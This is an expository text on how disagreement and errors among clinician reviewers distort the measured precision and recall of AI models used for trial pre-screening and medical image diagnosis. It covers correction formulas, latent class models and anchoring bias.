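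If two reviewers label every case and a third independently labels only those on which they disagree, the labels are the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change a case on which the first two agree. However, this design gives the third reviewer great influence when eligible patients are rare. In the example of A and B, two patients are eligible by agreement and four depend on the third reviewer, so the reference will contain between two and six eligible patients. A model that flagged all six would have a precision of 33% if the third reviewer rejected the four, and 100% if the reviewer accepted them.

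In an adjudicated panel, the reviewers discuss the cases they disagree on, usually until they reach agreement. One reviewer can point out something the others missed, but a confident or senior reviewer can also win the argument without being right.

Researchers sometimes use different rules for resolving disagreements within one study. For *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, three annotators checked 1,015 of TrialGPT's judgements on single criteria. They used the eligibility label that at least two of them chose, and discussed the case if all three chose differently. If all three disagreed about whether the model's explanation was correct, it was automatically labelled "partially correct". The reference set of sentences in the patient's notes relevant to a criterion included every sentence that any annotator had picked.

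Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, show how much practice varies in a field with regulated products. They reviewed the published evidence for 36 AI products that read eye images and had regulatory approval in Europe, Australia or the United States. Studies had used 167 datasets to measure diagnostic accuracy:

| People who graded each dataset | Datasets |
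|---|---|
| One | 29 (17%) |
| Two | 43 (26%) |
| Three or more | 41 (25%) |
| Not specified | 54 (32%) |

When graders differed, some studies settled the disagreement by discussion or majority vote, some passed the images round until everyone agreed, and others asked a senior clinician to decide. Some single-grader studies rechecked only the cases where the grader and the AI disagreed, which biases the results in the AI's favour, as described earlier. Most studies gave the graders' profession, but many described their experience only with words such as "trained" or "expert".

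### Two panels reading the same chest X-rays

If a panel's labels are reliable, a second panel of similar experts should produce nearly the same ones. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, using 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. To include many abnormal images, they chose 500 that were probably abnormal and 600 that were probably normal.

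Nine board-certified radiologists took part, in groups of four and five. For each image, the researchers randomly chose three radiologists from each group to form two separate panels. Each radiologist first worked alone, marking six findings as present or absent, with a "hedge" option for two of them. Each panel then discussed its disagreements online. Members took turns relabeling the image and leaving comments, anonymously and at times that suited them. After two rounds, a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

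Duggan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. They first compared one random radiologist from each panel, then the two panels' combined answers:

| Finding | Single radiologists | Majority vote | Present if any of the three saw it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
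| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority voting improved agreement for every finding. Discussion then greatly improved agreement on fractures and fluid in the lungs, made little difference for three other findings, and slightly reduced agreement on nodules because one panel hedged more often than the other. Within each panel, discussion resolved 88% of the disagreements in two rounds, but the two panels sometimes reached opposite answers. For example, some radiologists in each panel saw a small collapsed area at the top of the left lung in one image, and after discussion one panel recorded it as present while the other recorded it as absent.

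The best method depended on why the radiologists disagreed. Radiologists who missed a fracture had usually overlooked it, and they generally accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. Counting a fracture as present if any of the three had seen it therefore worked as well as a discussion. For fluid in the lungs, they disagreed mainly about where to draw the line between a normal image and a mildly abnormal one, and Duggan and colleagues recommend agreeing on clear thresholds beforehand. With opacities, the radiologists saw the same cloudy area but disagreed about what it was. Counting an opacity as present if any radiologist reported it was no better than relying on a single radiologist, and the researchers suggest that another kind of scan may be needed.

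Trial pre-screening has similar problems. A reviewer can overlook one line about dialysis in a long chart, and two reviewers can apply different thresholds for "clinically significant" or disagree about whether Alzheimer's or Lewy body disease explains a patient's hallucinations. The any-reader rule needs care here because the overlooked fact will often be one that excludes the patient. It therefore makes more sense to accept any reviewer's well-documented reason for exclusion than any reviewer's judgment that the patient is eligible.

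Even after discussion, one panel reported more positives than the other for every finding except fractures, by 25 to 66 images per finding. A model that exactly reproduced the labels of the panel with more positives would have had at least 25 false positives for each of those findings if scored against the other panel's labels. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to show which panel was right, so their figures measure whether labels can be reproduced, not whether they are correct, since both panels could make the same mistake.

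### What a consensus label leaves out

Researchers often publish only the answer a panel agreed on. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, which tested public chatbots on preventing foot ulcers in people with diabetes, five experts wrote the reference answers for 20 cases. Working independently, they all gave the same risk category and screening frequency in every case. For referral, which had four options, all five agreed in only 11 cases, one expert dissented in four, and they split three to two in the other five. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.57 for referral.

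The experts resolved these splits before they fixed the answer key. Two blinded reviewers then scored 100 chatbot answers and agreed on every referral judgement (kappa = 1). This agreement means only that the key was easy to apply. In the five closely split cases, a chatbot would lose as many marks for choosing the option two experts had originally preferred as for choosing one no expert had supported.

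Even an expert can't be expected to score well on cases where clinicians disagree. If five experts split three to two on a case, one picked at random will match the majority 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two options. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the more general point that an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random when the reference answers are very uncertain. A high score is therefore almost always impossible without a fairly certain reference. A model's modest score on disputed cases could mean that the model is weak or that the cases are hard, and the consensus labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

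In some studies, nobody records the clinicians' first opinions. Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, had five clinicians with more than 20 years' experience work together to diagnose 110 photographs of mouths. The clinicians had to reach a unanimous decision on each photograph, and the researchers did not keep their individual ratings. The researchers called kappa "not applicable" because each case had only one label, but they could have calculated it if each clinician had written down a diagnosis before the discussion. ChatGPT-4o matched the panel on 85 of the 100 photographs that showed a lesion, and the panel judged ten of its 15 wrong diagnoses plausible. Some panel members may have initially thought of the same diagnoses, but there is no way to check.

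Separate opinions can also be hard to recover from published data. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with individual dermatologists, using a public collection of photographs that patients took of their own skin. Three dermatologists had assessed 716 of the cases, but all three considered the images good enough to judge in only 318. The researchers reconstructed each dermatologist's list of diagnoses from the public labels and kept 78 cases. These 78 had more possible diagnoses per case than the other 240, and the dermatologists had been less confident about them.

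Labels that leave out the minority view can make a model's estimate of its own uncertainty misleading. Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers long enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz et al. (2023) used labels from a vote to set such a system to include the right skin condition 72% of the time. When they checked it against the dermatologists' own annotations, it fell short of that target by 10% on average.

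### Error to remove or information to keep

Researchers disagree about how to treat these splits. Some think disagreement is mostly error, and that more reviewers, better instructions and discussion will remove it. In the X-ray study, radiologists who had missed fractures usually accepted the correction, which supports this view. Others think clinicians often disagree because the case is unclear, and that a single label hides that uncertainty.

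Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) argue for the second view in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, although they accept that both causes exist. They distinguish annotation uncertainty, which comes from mistakes, inexperience or poor instructions, from inherent uncertainty, which arises when the available information isn't enough to determine the answer. More reviewers and better training can reduce annotation uncertainty but generally not inherent uncertainty.

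In one study, six dermatologists each ranked the possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions, with 419 diagnoses to choose from. For one photograph, five of the six listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Two AI models each gave three possible diagnoses for the same photograph. Both included haemangioma, but only one included melanoma. If haemangioma were the single correct label, both models would be counted as correct, although one had missed a possible cancer.

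Instead of a single label, Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities that were consistent with the dermatologists' lists. They scored each AI model against the most likely diagnosis in every set and averaged the results. For the photograph above, the model that left out melanoma scored 70% and the other 100%. The results depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists, which is hard to measure, so they repeated the calculation for a range of trust levels. (They used one level for all six dermatologists, whereas other statistical models estimate a separate error rate for each reviewer.)

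At a medium level of trust, the most likely diagnosis was uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases. A model's accuracy on the whole dataset varied by up to 4% depending on which of the 1,000 sets of labels was the reference, which is enough to matter when choosing between similar models. When the models had to match the two or three most likely diagnoses instead of only the first, their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed.

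Stutz and colleagues also asked two dermatologists to look at cases with especially uncertain labels. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to mistakes. This review was small and informal, so it is weak evidence about the exact proportions.

A much larger dataset partly supports this finding. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed physicians' judgements of whether a chatbot's answers in OpenAI's health conversations met written criteria, such as asking for missing details. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, and those judging the same case disagreed 22.5% of the time. Since they marked 77% of the criteria as met, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37.

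Harsh or lenient graders were not the main cause of the disagreement. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case and describe it as disagreement that no feature they tested could explain. This overstates the disagreement, because the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers. Judging by the split rate, disagreement about the same case still accounts for about 60% of the variation.

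They then compared cases by the type of uncertainty that another group of physicians had identified in the conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more about medically ambiguous questions than about clear ones, perhaps because they could agree that an answer should admit the ambiguity. They disagreed about twice as often when information was missing, but this explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Some of it may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, which can't be measured here because no physician in the dataset graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists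 who had diagnosed atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) in a breast biopsy gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time when they looked at it again.

The two studies classify missing information differently because they consider different people's ability to supply it. Stutz and colleagues treat it as inherent because a dermatologist who has only a photograph can't examine the patient, while Borgohain and Mariathas call it reducible because whoever writes the test case could add the details. In pre-screening, the uncertainty from a missing kidney test is inherent for a reviewer who has only the chart, but reducible for a hospital that can phone the patient or order the test. A third reviewer with the same chart can break the tie but can't supply the result, so "unknown" would be a more accurate label than "eligible" or "ineligible".

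Other disagreements do have a right answer. If one reviewer overlooked a line in the notes, the other can point it out, and the corrected label should replace the first one. If they interpret a criterion differently, the trial's team can say what it meant, and the answer will apply to every later patient. Discussion is useful partly because it shows which kind of disagreement the reviewers have. But reviewers may be reluctant to explain their answers. Rick, Mallett and colleagues (2020), in *Test evaluation trials present different challenges for trial managers*, drew on ten British trials of medical tests and found that clinicians can feel that a study is testing them personally, which led to incomplete data in three of the trials. Anonymous discussion, as in the X-ray study, probably helps.

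Researchers can keep both kinds of information by recording each reviewer's first answer, the reason for any split and the final label. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting a model's results separately for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they disagreed. In pre-screening, the disputed cases should not be dropped. In the example of A and B, dropping them would remove only 4% of the patients, but four of the six whom either clinician had considered eligible.

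## How errors in the reference change precision and recall

When two clinicians disagree about a patient whose eligibility has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. A study that uses either clinician's labels as the reference will count some of the model's correct answers as errors, and may count some of its errors as correct. Even a few mistakes by the clinician can make the measured precision and recall far too low or far too high, depending mainly on whether the model makes the same mistakes.

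### A flawless model scored against a good reviewer

Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients are eligible for a trial, a prevalence of 5%, and a model judges all 10,000 correctly. A clinician who labels the same patients blind finds 450 of the 500 eligible ones (a recall of 0.90) and rejects 9,310 of the 9,500 ineligible ones (a specificity of 0.98). With the clinician's labels as the reference, the flawless model gets this table:

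| | Reviewer: eligible | Reviewer: ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Model: eligible | 450 | 50 |
| Model: ineligible | 190 | 9,310 |

Suppose a model correctly classifies 10,000 patients, 500 of whom are eligible, but the clinician used as the reference wrongly accepts 2% of the ineligible patients and wrongly rejects 10% of the eligible ones. The model's measured precision is 450/500, or 0.90, and its measured recall is 450/640, or 0.70. All 240 of its apparent errors are the clinician's. Most are false acceptances, because 2% of the 9,500 ineligible patients is 190, while 10% of the 500 eligible patients is only 50.

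The same calculation works for other models and reviewers. Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* and *c* the model's true recall and specificity, and *a* and *b* the reviewer's. The share of all patients whom both call eligible is

J = p·s·a + (1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − b)

The term p·s·a covers eligible patients whom both recognise, and the rest covers ineligible patients whom both wrongly accept. Dividing J by the share of patients the model flags gives the measured precision, and dividing it by the share the reviewer accepts gives the measured recall:

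Measured precision = J / [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Measured recall = J / [p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the model's and the reviewer's errors are independent given the patient's true eligibility. The model must be equally likely to miss an eligible patient whether or not the reviewer missed them, and equally likely to accept an ineligible patient whether or not the reviewer accepted them.

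For a flawless model, *s* and *c* are both 1 and the formulas become simple. Its measured precision equals the reviewer's recall, and its measured recall equals the reviewer's precision. The reviewer's precision falls as eligible patients become rarer, so the flawless model's measured recall falls too:

| Prevalence | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
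| 5% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.31 |

With this reviewer, a flawless model would have a measured recall of 0.97 at 45% prevalence, as in the 2023 study by den Hamer and colleagues, and 0.77 at 7% prevalence, as in the Alzheimer's study.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found the same pattern in simulations of medical imaging. Researchers in that field often use a language model to turn written radiology reports into yes-or-no labels, then score image-reading software against them. At a prevalence of 10%, software that read every image correctly had a measured recall of about 53% when the labels missed no disease but had a specificity of 90%. (The abstract gives 53% for a specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% for that.) Measured specificity stayed above 98%. At a prevalence of 90% the pattern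 reversed, and labels that missed 10% of disease cases cut measured specificity to about 53%.

Errors in the reference also lower the measured precision and recall of imperfect models. At 5% prevalence, a second clinician who was as accurate as the reviewer but made unrelated mistakes would have a true precision of 0.70 and a true recall of 0.90. Scored against the reviewer, both would be 0.64.

Independent errors can also give a less accurate model a slightly higher measured recall than a flawless one. A model that finds all 500 eligible patients but wrongly flags 950 others has a measured recall of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the flawless model, because the reviewer also wrongly accepted 19 of those 950 patients. Its measured precision is only 0.32, so anyone who looks at both measures would still prefer the flawless model.

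### A kidney test that could not beat its reference

Doctors usually diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in blood creatinine. Creatinine can look normal while the kidneys are failing, according to *Biomarkers for early diagnosis of AKI in the ICU*, a 2012 review that draws on work by Waikar and colleagues. Newer tests measure proteins that signal the injury itself, such as NGAL (neutrophil gelatinase-associated lipocalin). If researchers score an NGAL test against creatinine, every patient with high NGAL and normal creatinine counts as a false positive. The review notes that such a patient may have a kidney injury that creatinine did not show.

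If 20% of patients have an injury, and creatinine rises in 70% of them and in 10% of everyone else, a flawless new test would have a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.64 when measured against creatinine. The kidney specialist Chirag Parikh said in the laboratory magazine CAP Today that a new test can't look better than the existing one while the existing one is the gold standard, because the new test's false positives might be where it improves on the existing test.

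Researchers got around this by looking at the patients' outcomes. The University of Cincinnati's *New Biomarker Test Allows Early Detection of Adverse Prognosis* (2011) describes a study at several hospitals in which NGAL identified critically ill patients who later did badly, even though their creatinine had not risen enough for a diagnosis. So at least some of the apparent false positives were probably real injuries. The outcomes don't show how many, since critically ill patients can do badly for other reasons.

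In pre-screening, a rough equivalent is for staff to ask the trial's investigator about a patient whom the model flagged and the reviewer rejected, or to invite that patient to a screening visit.

### When the model shares the reviewer's mistakes

Now suppose a second model gives exactly the reviewer's answer for every patient, mistakes included. It flags the same 640 people, so its measured precision and recall are both 1.00. In truth it misses 50 eligible patients and flags 190 ineligible ones. The table compares it with the flawless model and two others, all at 5% prevalence and scored against the same reviewer:

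| Model | True precision | True recall | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Copies half the reviewer's mistakes, makes no others | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Copies all the reviewer's mistakes, makes no others | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| As accurate as the reviewer, with unrelated mistakes | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The models in the last two rows are equally accurate, but one has perfect scores and the other has mediocre ones. The measured ranking of the first three models is the reverse of their true ranking.

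If a model's only mistakes are ones it copies from the reviewer, its measured precision is too high once it copies about 21% of the reviewer's mistakes. Its measured recall stays too low until it copies about 75%. A study can therefore overstate precision and understate recall for the same model, as in the second row.

Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated how far the overlap of errors alone can move a score. They took a model with a recall and specificity of 95%, at 10% prevalence, and labels with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The range for measured recall was 37 percentage points wide, which works out as 63% to 100%. Independent errors give 65%, close to the bottom. Their repeated simulations drew the model's errors and the label errors independently, so the consistent underestimation they report depends on that assumption. (One of their illustrations also puts the best possible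 measured recall at 81.6%. That figure divides by the model's positives instead of the labels' positives, and the paper's own formula gives 91.2%.)

*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) also warns that errors shared by a test and an imperfect reference can make the test look better or worse than it is.

In pre-screening, the clinician's and the model's mistakes are most likely to be unrelated when the clinician labels charts blind and errs by overlooking things. If a tired reviewer misses a line about dialysis in the fortieth chart of the day, a language model has no particular reason to miss it too. The reviewer may be just as unlikely to repeat the model's mistakes, such as misreading an abbreviation.

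The reviewer and the model can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Both read the same notes, so if a doctor has recorded Lewy body disease as Alzheimer's, both will probably accept the patient for an Alzheimer's trial. That is an error if "truly eligible" means what a full screening visit would establish, but not if it means what the records support. Both are also more likely to go wrong on harder charts. Seeing the model's answer before deciding can also make the reviewer more likely to repeat its mistakes.

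The opposite can happen when the reviewer and the model treat gaps in the chart differently. If the reviewer marks an unrecorded condition as absent and the model marks it as present, they will disagree on nearly every chart with such a gap, and the model's measured scores could be even lower than if their errors were independent.

A model can also learn the reference's mistakes in training. If a hospital's screeners tend to leave out borderline patients, a model trained on their past decisions may learn to leave them out too. If the model is then evaluated against more decisions by the same screeners, these omissions will be counted as correct.

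In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much changing the reference matters in a case of this kind. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an image classifier. The classifier had learned from labels in the same public collection as the X-rays. A radiologist and two radiology residents then relabelled the images without seeing the original labels, and judged 23 of the 50 to be indeterminate.

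The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the collection's labels, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when scored against the panel's labels on the 27 images the panel could decide, but this gain was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the difference between the two results came from leaving out the 23 indeterminate images, since the gain on the other 27 was also non-significant with the collection's labels.

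The panel reversed five of those 27 labels, all from healthy to diseased. On two of the five images, the classifier had agreed with the old label, so 51 decisions to follow it changed from correct to wrong. On the other three, it had disagreed with the old label, so 101 such decisions changed from wrong to correct. The classifier therefore shared some of the collection's apparent mistakes, but it didn't agree with the disputed labels especially often. Baltay and colleagues conclude that their data don't support a shared bias. They don't claim that the panel was right, since its three members agreed only slightly better than chance on the exact grade (a kappa of 0.18).

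### Correcting for known reviewer errors

If researchers know the reviewer's error rates, they can work backwards from the measured counts to the true ones. In the example, the model flagged 500 patients and the reviewer confirmed 450. With a specificity of 0.98, the reviewer accepts 2% of patients even when none is eligible, which would be 10 of the 500 flagged patients and 200 of all 10,000. Subtracting that background from both counts gives the corrected recall:

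True recall = (confirmed − (1 − b) × flagged) / (accepted by reviewer − (1 − b) × all patients) = (450 − 10) / (640 − 200) = 440/440 = 1.00

The corrected precision also needs the reviewer's recall, *a*:

True precision = (confirmed − (1 − b) × flagged) / (flagged × (a + b − 1)) = 440 / (500 × 0.88) = 1.00

Both formulas recover the flawless model's real scores. Gart and Buck published a correction of this kind in 1966. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues published another in 1981 and noted that prevalence becomes very important when the reference is imperfect. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares the 1981 method with a later one by Brenner, and both need the reference's sensitivity and specificity. The paper's supplement shows that Gart and Buck's formula simplifies to the 1981 one. *Correcting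 Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022) derives the correction again and says the earlier papers gave too little detail for anyone to check their derivations.

The correction for recall is very sensitive to the reviewer's specificity when eligible patients are rare. The table applies it to the same counts (500 flagged, 640 accepted, 450 in common) with different assumptions about the reviewer:

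| Assumed reviewer specificity | Corrected recall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 |
| 99.5% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.82 |
| 98.5% | 0.90 |
| 98% | 1.00 |
| 97% | 1.28 |

A recall of 1.28 is impossible, so a specificity of 97% doesn't fit these counts if the errors are independent. Any specificity of 98% or higher does fit, and the recall could then be anywhere between 0.70 and 1.00. To measure a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point, researchers would have to check the reviewer on about 3,000 ineligible patients whose status they knew from a better source. At 20 minutes a chart, the review would take 1,000 hours, and a study that had a better source for 3,000 patients would have little need for the reviewer.

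In pre-screening, researchers can sometimes use the criteria that have definite answers to set a rough upper limit on the reviewers' precision. For example, checking age and sex in the TREC labels shows that the assessors' precision was at most about 98%.

The correction also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the reviewer's. For the model that copies the reviewer, it gives a recall of 1.43 and a precision of 1.11, which are clearly wrong because neither measure can exceed 1. For the model that copies half the reviewer's mistakes, the corrected recall is 1.21, although its true recall is 0.95. Simulations with dependent errors have also produced impossible values, especially when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. If a model shared only a few of the reviewer's mistakes and also made some of its own, the corrected figures could be too high and still look plausible.

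### Inferring the truth from several raters

Latent class models treat the truth as a hidden (latent) variable and estimate it together with each rater's error rates, using only the pattern of agreement among the raters. The error rates therefore don't need to be known in advance.

Two raters who label the same patients produce a table with four cells, which gives three independent proportions. These are too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each rater's recall and specificity. Three raters produce eight possible combinations of answers, which give seven independent proportions, the same as the number of unknowns.

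Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two raters are enough to estimate error rates without a gold standard if they judge two groups of patients with different prevalences. Each group supplies three proportions, which gives six in total to estimate six unknowns, namely each rater's recall and specificity and each group's prevalence. The method requires at least two populations, the same recall and specificity in each of them, and independent errors (*Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, 2005). A pre-screening study could compare one model and one reviewer at two hospitals, but both would probably be less accurate at a hospital with less complete records, which would violate the requirement of equal rates.

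Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* with medical records in mind. It estimates how often each rater gives each answer for each true answer. It handles any number of possible answers, so "unknown" could be one of them.

*Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) examines latent class models using the results of three hearing tests on 666 people. These data show how the procedure works with yes-or-no answers, with the tests standing in for three reviewers and hearing loss for eligibility.

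1. Start with a guess at the truth, such as the majority vote. Two or more tests were positive for 359 people, so treat those 359 as having hearing loss and the other 307 as not.
2. Score each test against the guess. Test 1 was positive for 309 of the 359, a recall of 86%, and for 31 of the 307, a false-positive rate of 10%. Calculate the same rates for tests 2 and 3. The estimated prevalence is 359/666, or 54%.
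3. Use those rates to recalculate each person's probability of hearing loss. Take someone who was positive on tests 2 and 3 but negative on test 1. Such a result has a probability of 0.102 for a person with hearing loss (0.14 × 0.79 × 0.92) and 0.024 for a person without it (0.90 × 0.09 × 0.28). Weighting these by the prevalence gives an 84% chance that this person has hearing loss.
4. Score the tests again, using the probabilities as fractions of a person. The person in step 3 now counts as 0.84 of a case and 0.16 of a non-case.
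5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing. The probability for the person in step 3 ends at 78%.

Steps 3 and 4 are the expectation and maximisation steps of the EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Unlike a majority vote, the method gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable, and it produces a probability for each person, not only a label.

The method assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the truth, so it treats all agreement beyond chance as evidence that the raters have recognised the truth. Suppose two clinicians who trained together make exactly the same mistakes, and a flawless model is the third rater. The method would estimate that both clinicians are perfect and that the model has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.70, just as if one clinician's labels had been the reference.

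### A perfect fit and wrong answers

The 666 people had also had a gold standard hearing assessment, which the procedure did not use. Pepe and Janes could therefore check its results:

| Positive tests | People | Estimated share with hearing loss | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 1% | 23% |
| One | 145 | 16% | 30% |
| Two | 152 | 83% | 42% |
| Three | 207 | 99% | 63% |

The model estimated the recall of the three tests at 84%, 76% and 90%, when the true values were 66%, 63% and 75%. It estimated their false-positive rates at 13%, 13% and 31%, when they were 40%, 36% and 54%. It also estimated the prevalence at 54%, when it was 42%. With these errors, the estimated precision of test 1 was 88%, when its true precision was 54%.

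The tests tended to make the same mistakes, and the procedure treated their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Pepe and Janes showed why by deriving formulas for the estimates. The more strongly a test's results are associated with the other tests' results, the further its estimated recall rises above the share of people it calls positive, and the further its estimated false-positive rate falls below that share.

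The three tests' results could not have revealed the problem. The model has seven unknowns and the data give seven independent proportions, so it reproduces all eight counts exactly whether or not the errors are independent. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

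Adding raters helps less than one might expect. With four or more, statisticians can add terms for shared errors, but they have to choose what form the sharing takes. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) found that the estimated error rates depend on the form chosen, and that it is generally almost impossible to tell from the data which form is right. Few pre-screening studies have ten independent reviewers, and *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of the method for tests of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, reports that this problem is typical with ten or fewer tests.

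Another problem arises if a model assumes two hidden states and there are really more. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, found that this violation can be too small for routine checks of fit to detect, yet large enough to cause major bias. Pre-screening could easily have a third state, because some charts don't contain enough information to settle eligibility. A two-state model would have to divide those patients between eligible and ineligible, and reviewers who use the same default for missing information would agree on them.

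Pepe and Janes also repeat an older objection, that accuracy has no clear meaning unless someone has defined the condition the tests are supposed to detect. A latent class model of three chart reviewers estimates how well each one identifies the patients the three tend to accept together. Those may be the patients whose charts look eligible rather than the patients who would pass the screening visit.

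### Replies to the criticism

Most statisticians who still use latent class models accept that errors are often correlated, and they try to model the correlation. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, a simulation study from July 2026, describes a family of such models, which need more data than the simple version. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that adding terms for correlation can leave more unknowns than the data can determine, so there is no unique answer. They developed an algorithm that limits the number of unknowns.

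Since the data seldom show which errors are correlated, researchers have to use what they know about the raters. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends specifying the pattern of correlation in advance where possible, based on how the tests work. For pre-screening, researchers might assume that two versions of one language model share errors, or that two nurses from the same team do. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* shows that three repeated observations per person can be enough even with a single test. Running the same language model three times on each chart would provide three observations, but if it misreads a note once it will probably misread it again, so the method would have to allow for heavily correlated errors.

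The most convincing reply is to get a more reliable result for some of the cases. According to NIH's summary of a follow-up by Albert and Dodd, having a gold standard result for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of the correlation. This weakens the main criticism considerably, but pre-screening has no gold standard. An investigator's ruling or a screening visit for a few dozen patients may be close enough.

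### Bounds without an assumption about shared errors

Researchers can also drop the assumption of independence and report the range of values that the data allow. *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* (2018), motivated by a kidney injury test, proposes such bounds because latent class models rely on strong assumptions that nobody can verify.

Suppose researchers evaluating the flawless model know the prevalence and the reviewer's error rates but not how the reviewer's errors overlap with the model's. They can work out that 190 of the 640 patients the reviewer accepted are ineligible. The model flagged 500 patients, including 450 of those 640. In the worst case, all 190 ineligible patients are among the 450, which leaves 260 eligible ones, and the other 50 flagged patients are ineligible too. The model's true precision and recall would then both be 260/500, or 0.52. In the best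 case, both are 1.00.

The model that copies the reviewer gives the same answers, so its true precision and recall must equal the reviewer's, 0.70 and 0.90, with no range of possible values. A perfect score against a reviewer therefore shows only that the model is as good as that reviewer.

A range from 0.52 to 1.00 is too wide to be much use, but routine recruitment can narrow it with little extra work. Staff would invite the 450 patients whom both the model and the reviewer accepted to a screening visit anyway. If the visits showed that all 450 were eligible, the model's true precision and recall would both be at least 0.90. Some patients will decline the visit, and those who attend may differ from them, so in practice the lower limit would be somewhat below 0.90.

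## Bias when the reviewer sees the model's answer

A clinician who has already read the model's answer can pick up its mistakes, which inflates the measured precision and recall.

The model's answer can influence the reference in three ways, all of which can occur in a single study. The first is anchoring, where a reviewer who sees a suggested answer tends to accept it. The second is reviewing only disagreements, which treats every case on which the model and the first reader agree as settled. The third is incorporation, where the model's answer helps decide which label counts as correct. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, list incorporation as one of five main groups of bias in such studies.

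### Anchoring

Suppose a model reports that Ruth meets the heart failure trial's limit on ejection fraction, and cites last spring's scan, which put it at 35%. The reviewer opens the chart at that page, sees 35% and marks the answer correct. Forty pages later, a letter from another clinic gives a newer result of 50%. A reviewer reading the chart without a suggested answer would have a fair chance of finding that letter, but one who is only checking the citation has little reason to read on. Agreeing is also less work than disagreeing, because a reviewer who disagrees has to find the right answer.

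The wording of the reviewer's task can add to the effect. In *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes*, GPT-4 answered 14 questions about each note, and two physicians read each response and said whether they agreed with it. A physician who would have written something slightly different could still reasonably say yes, so two reviewers will agree more often this way than if each wrote an answer independently.

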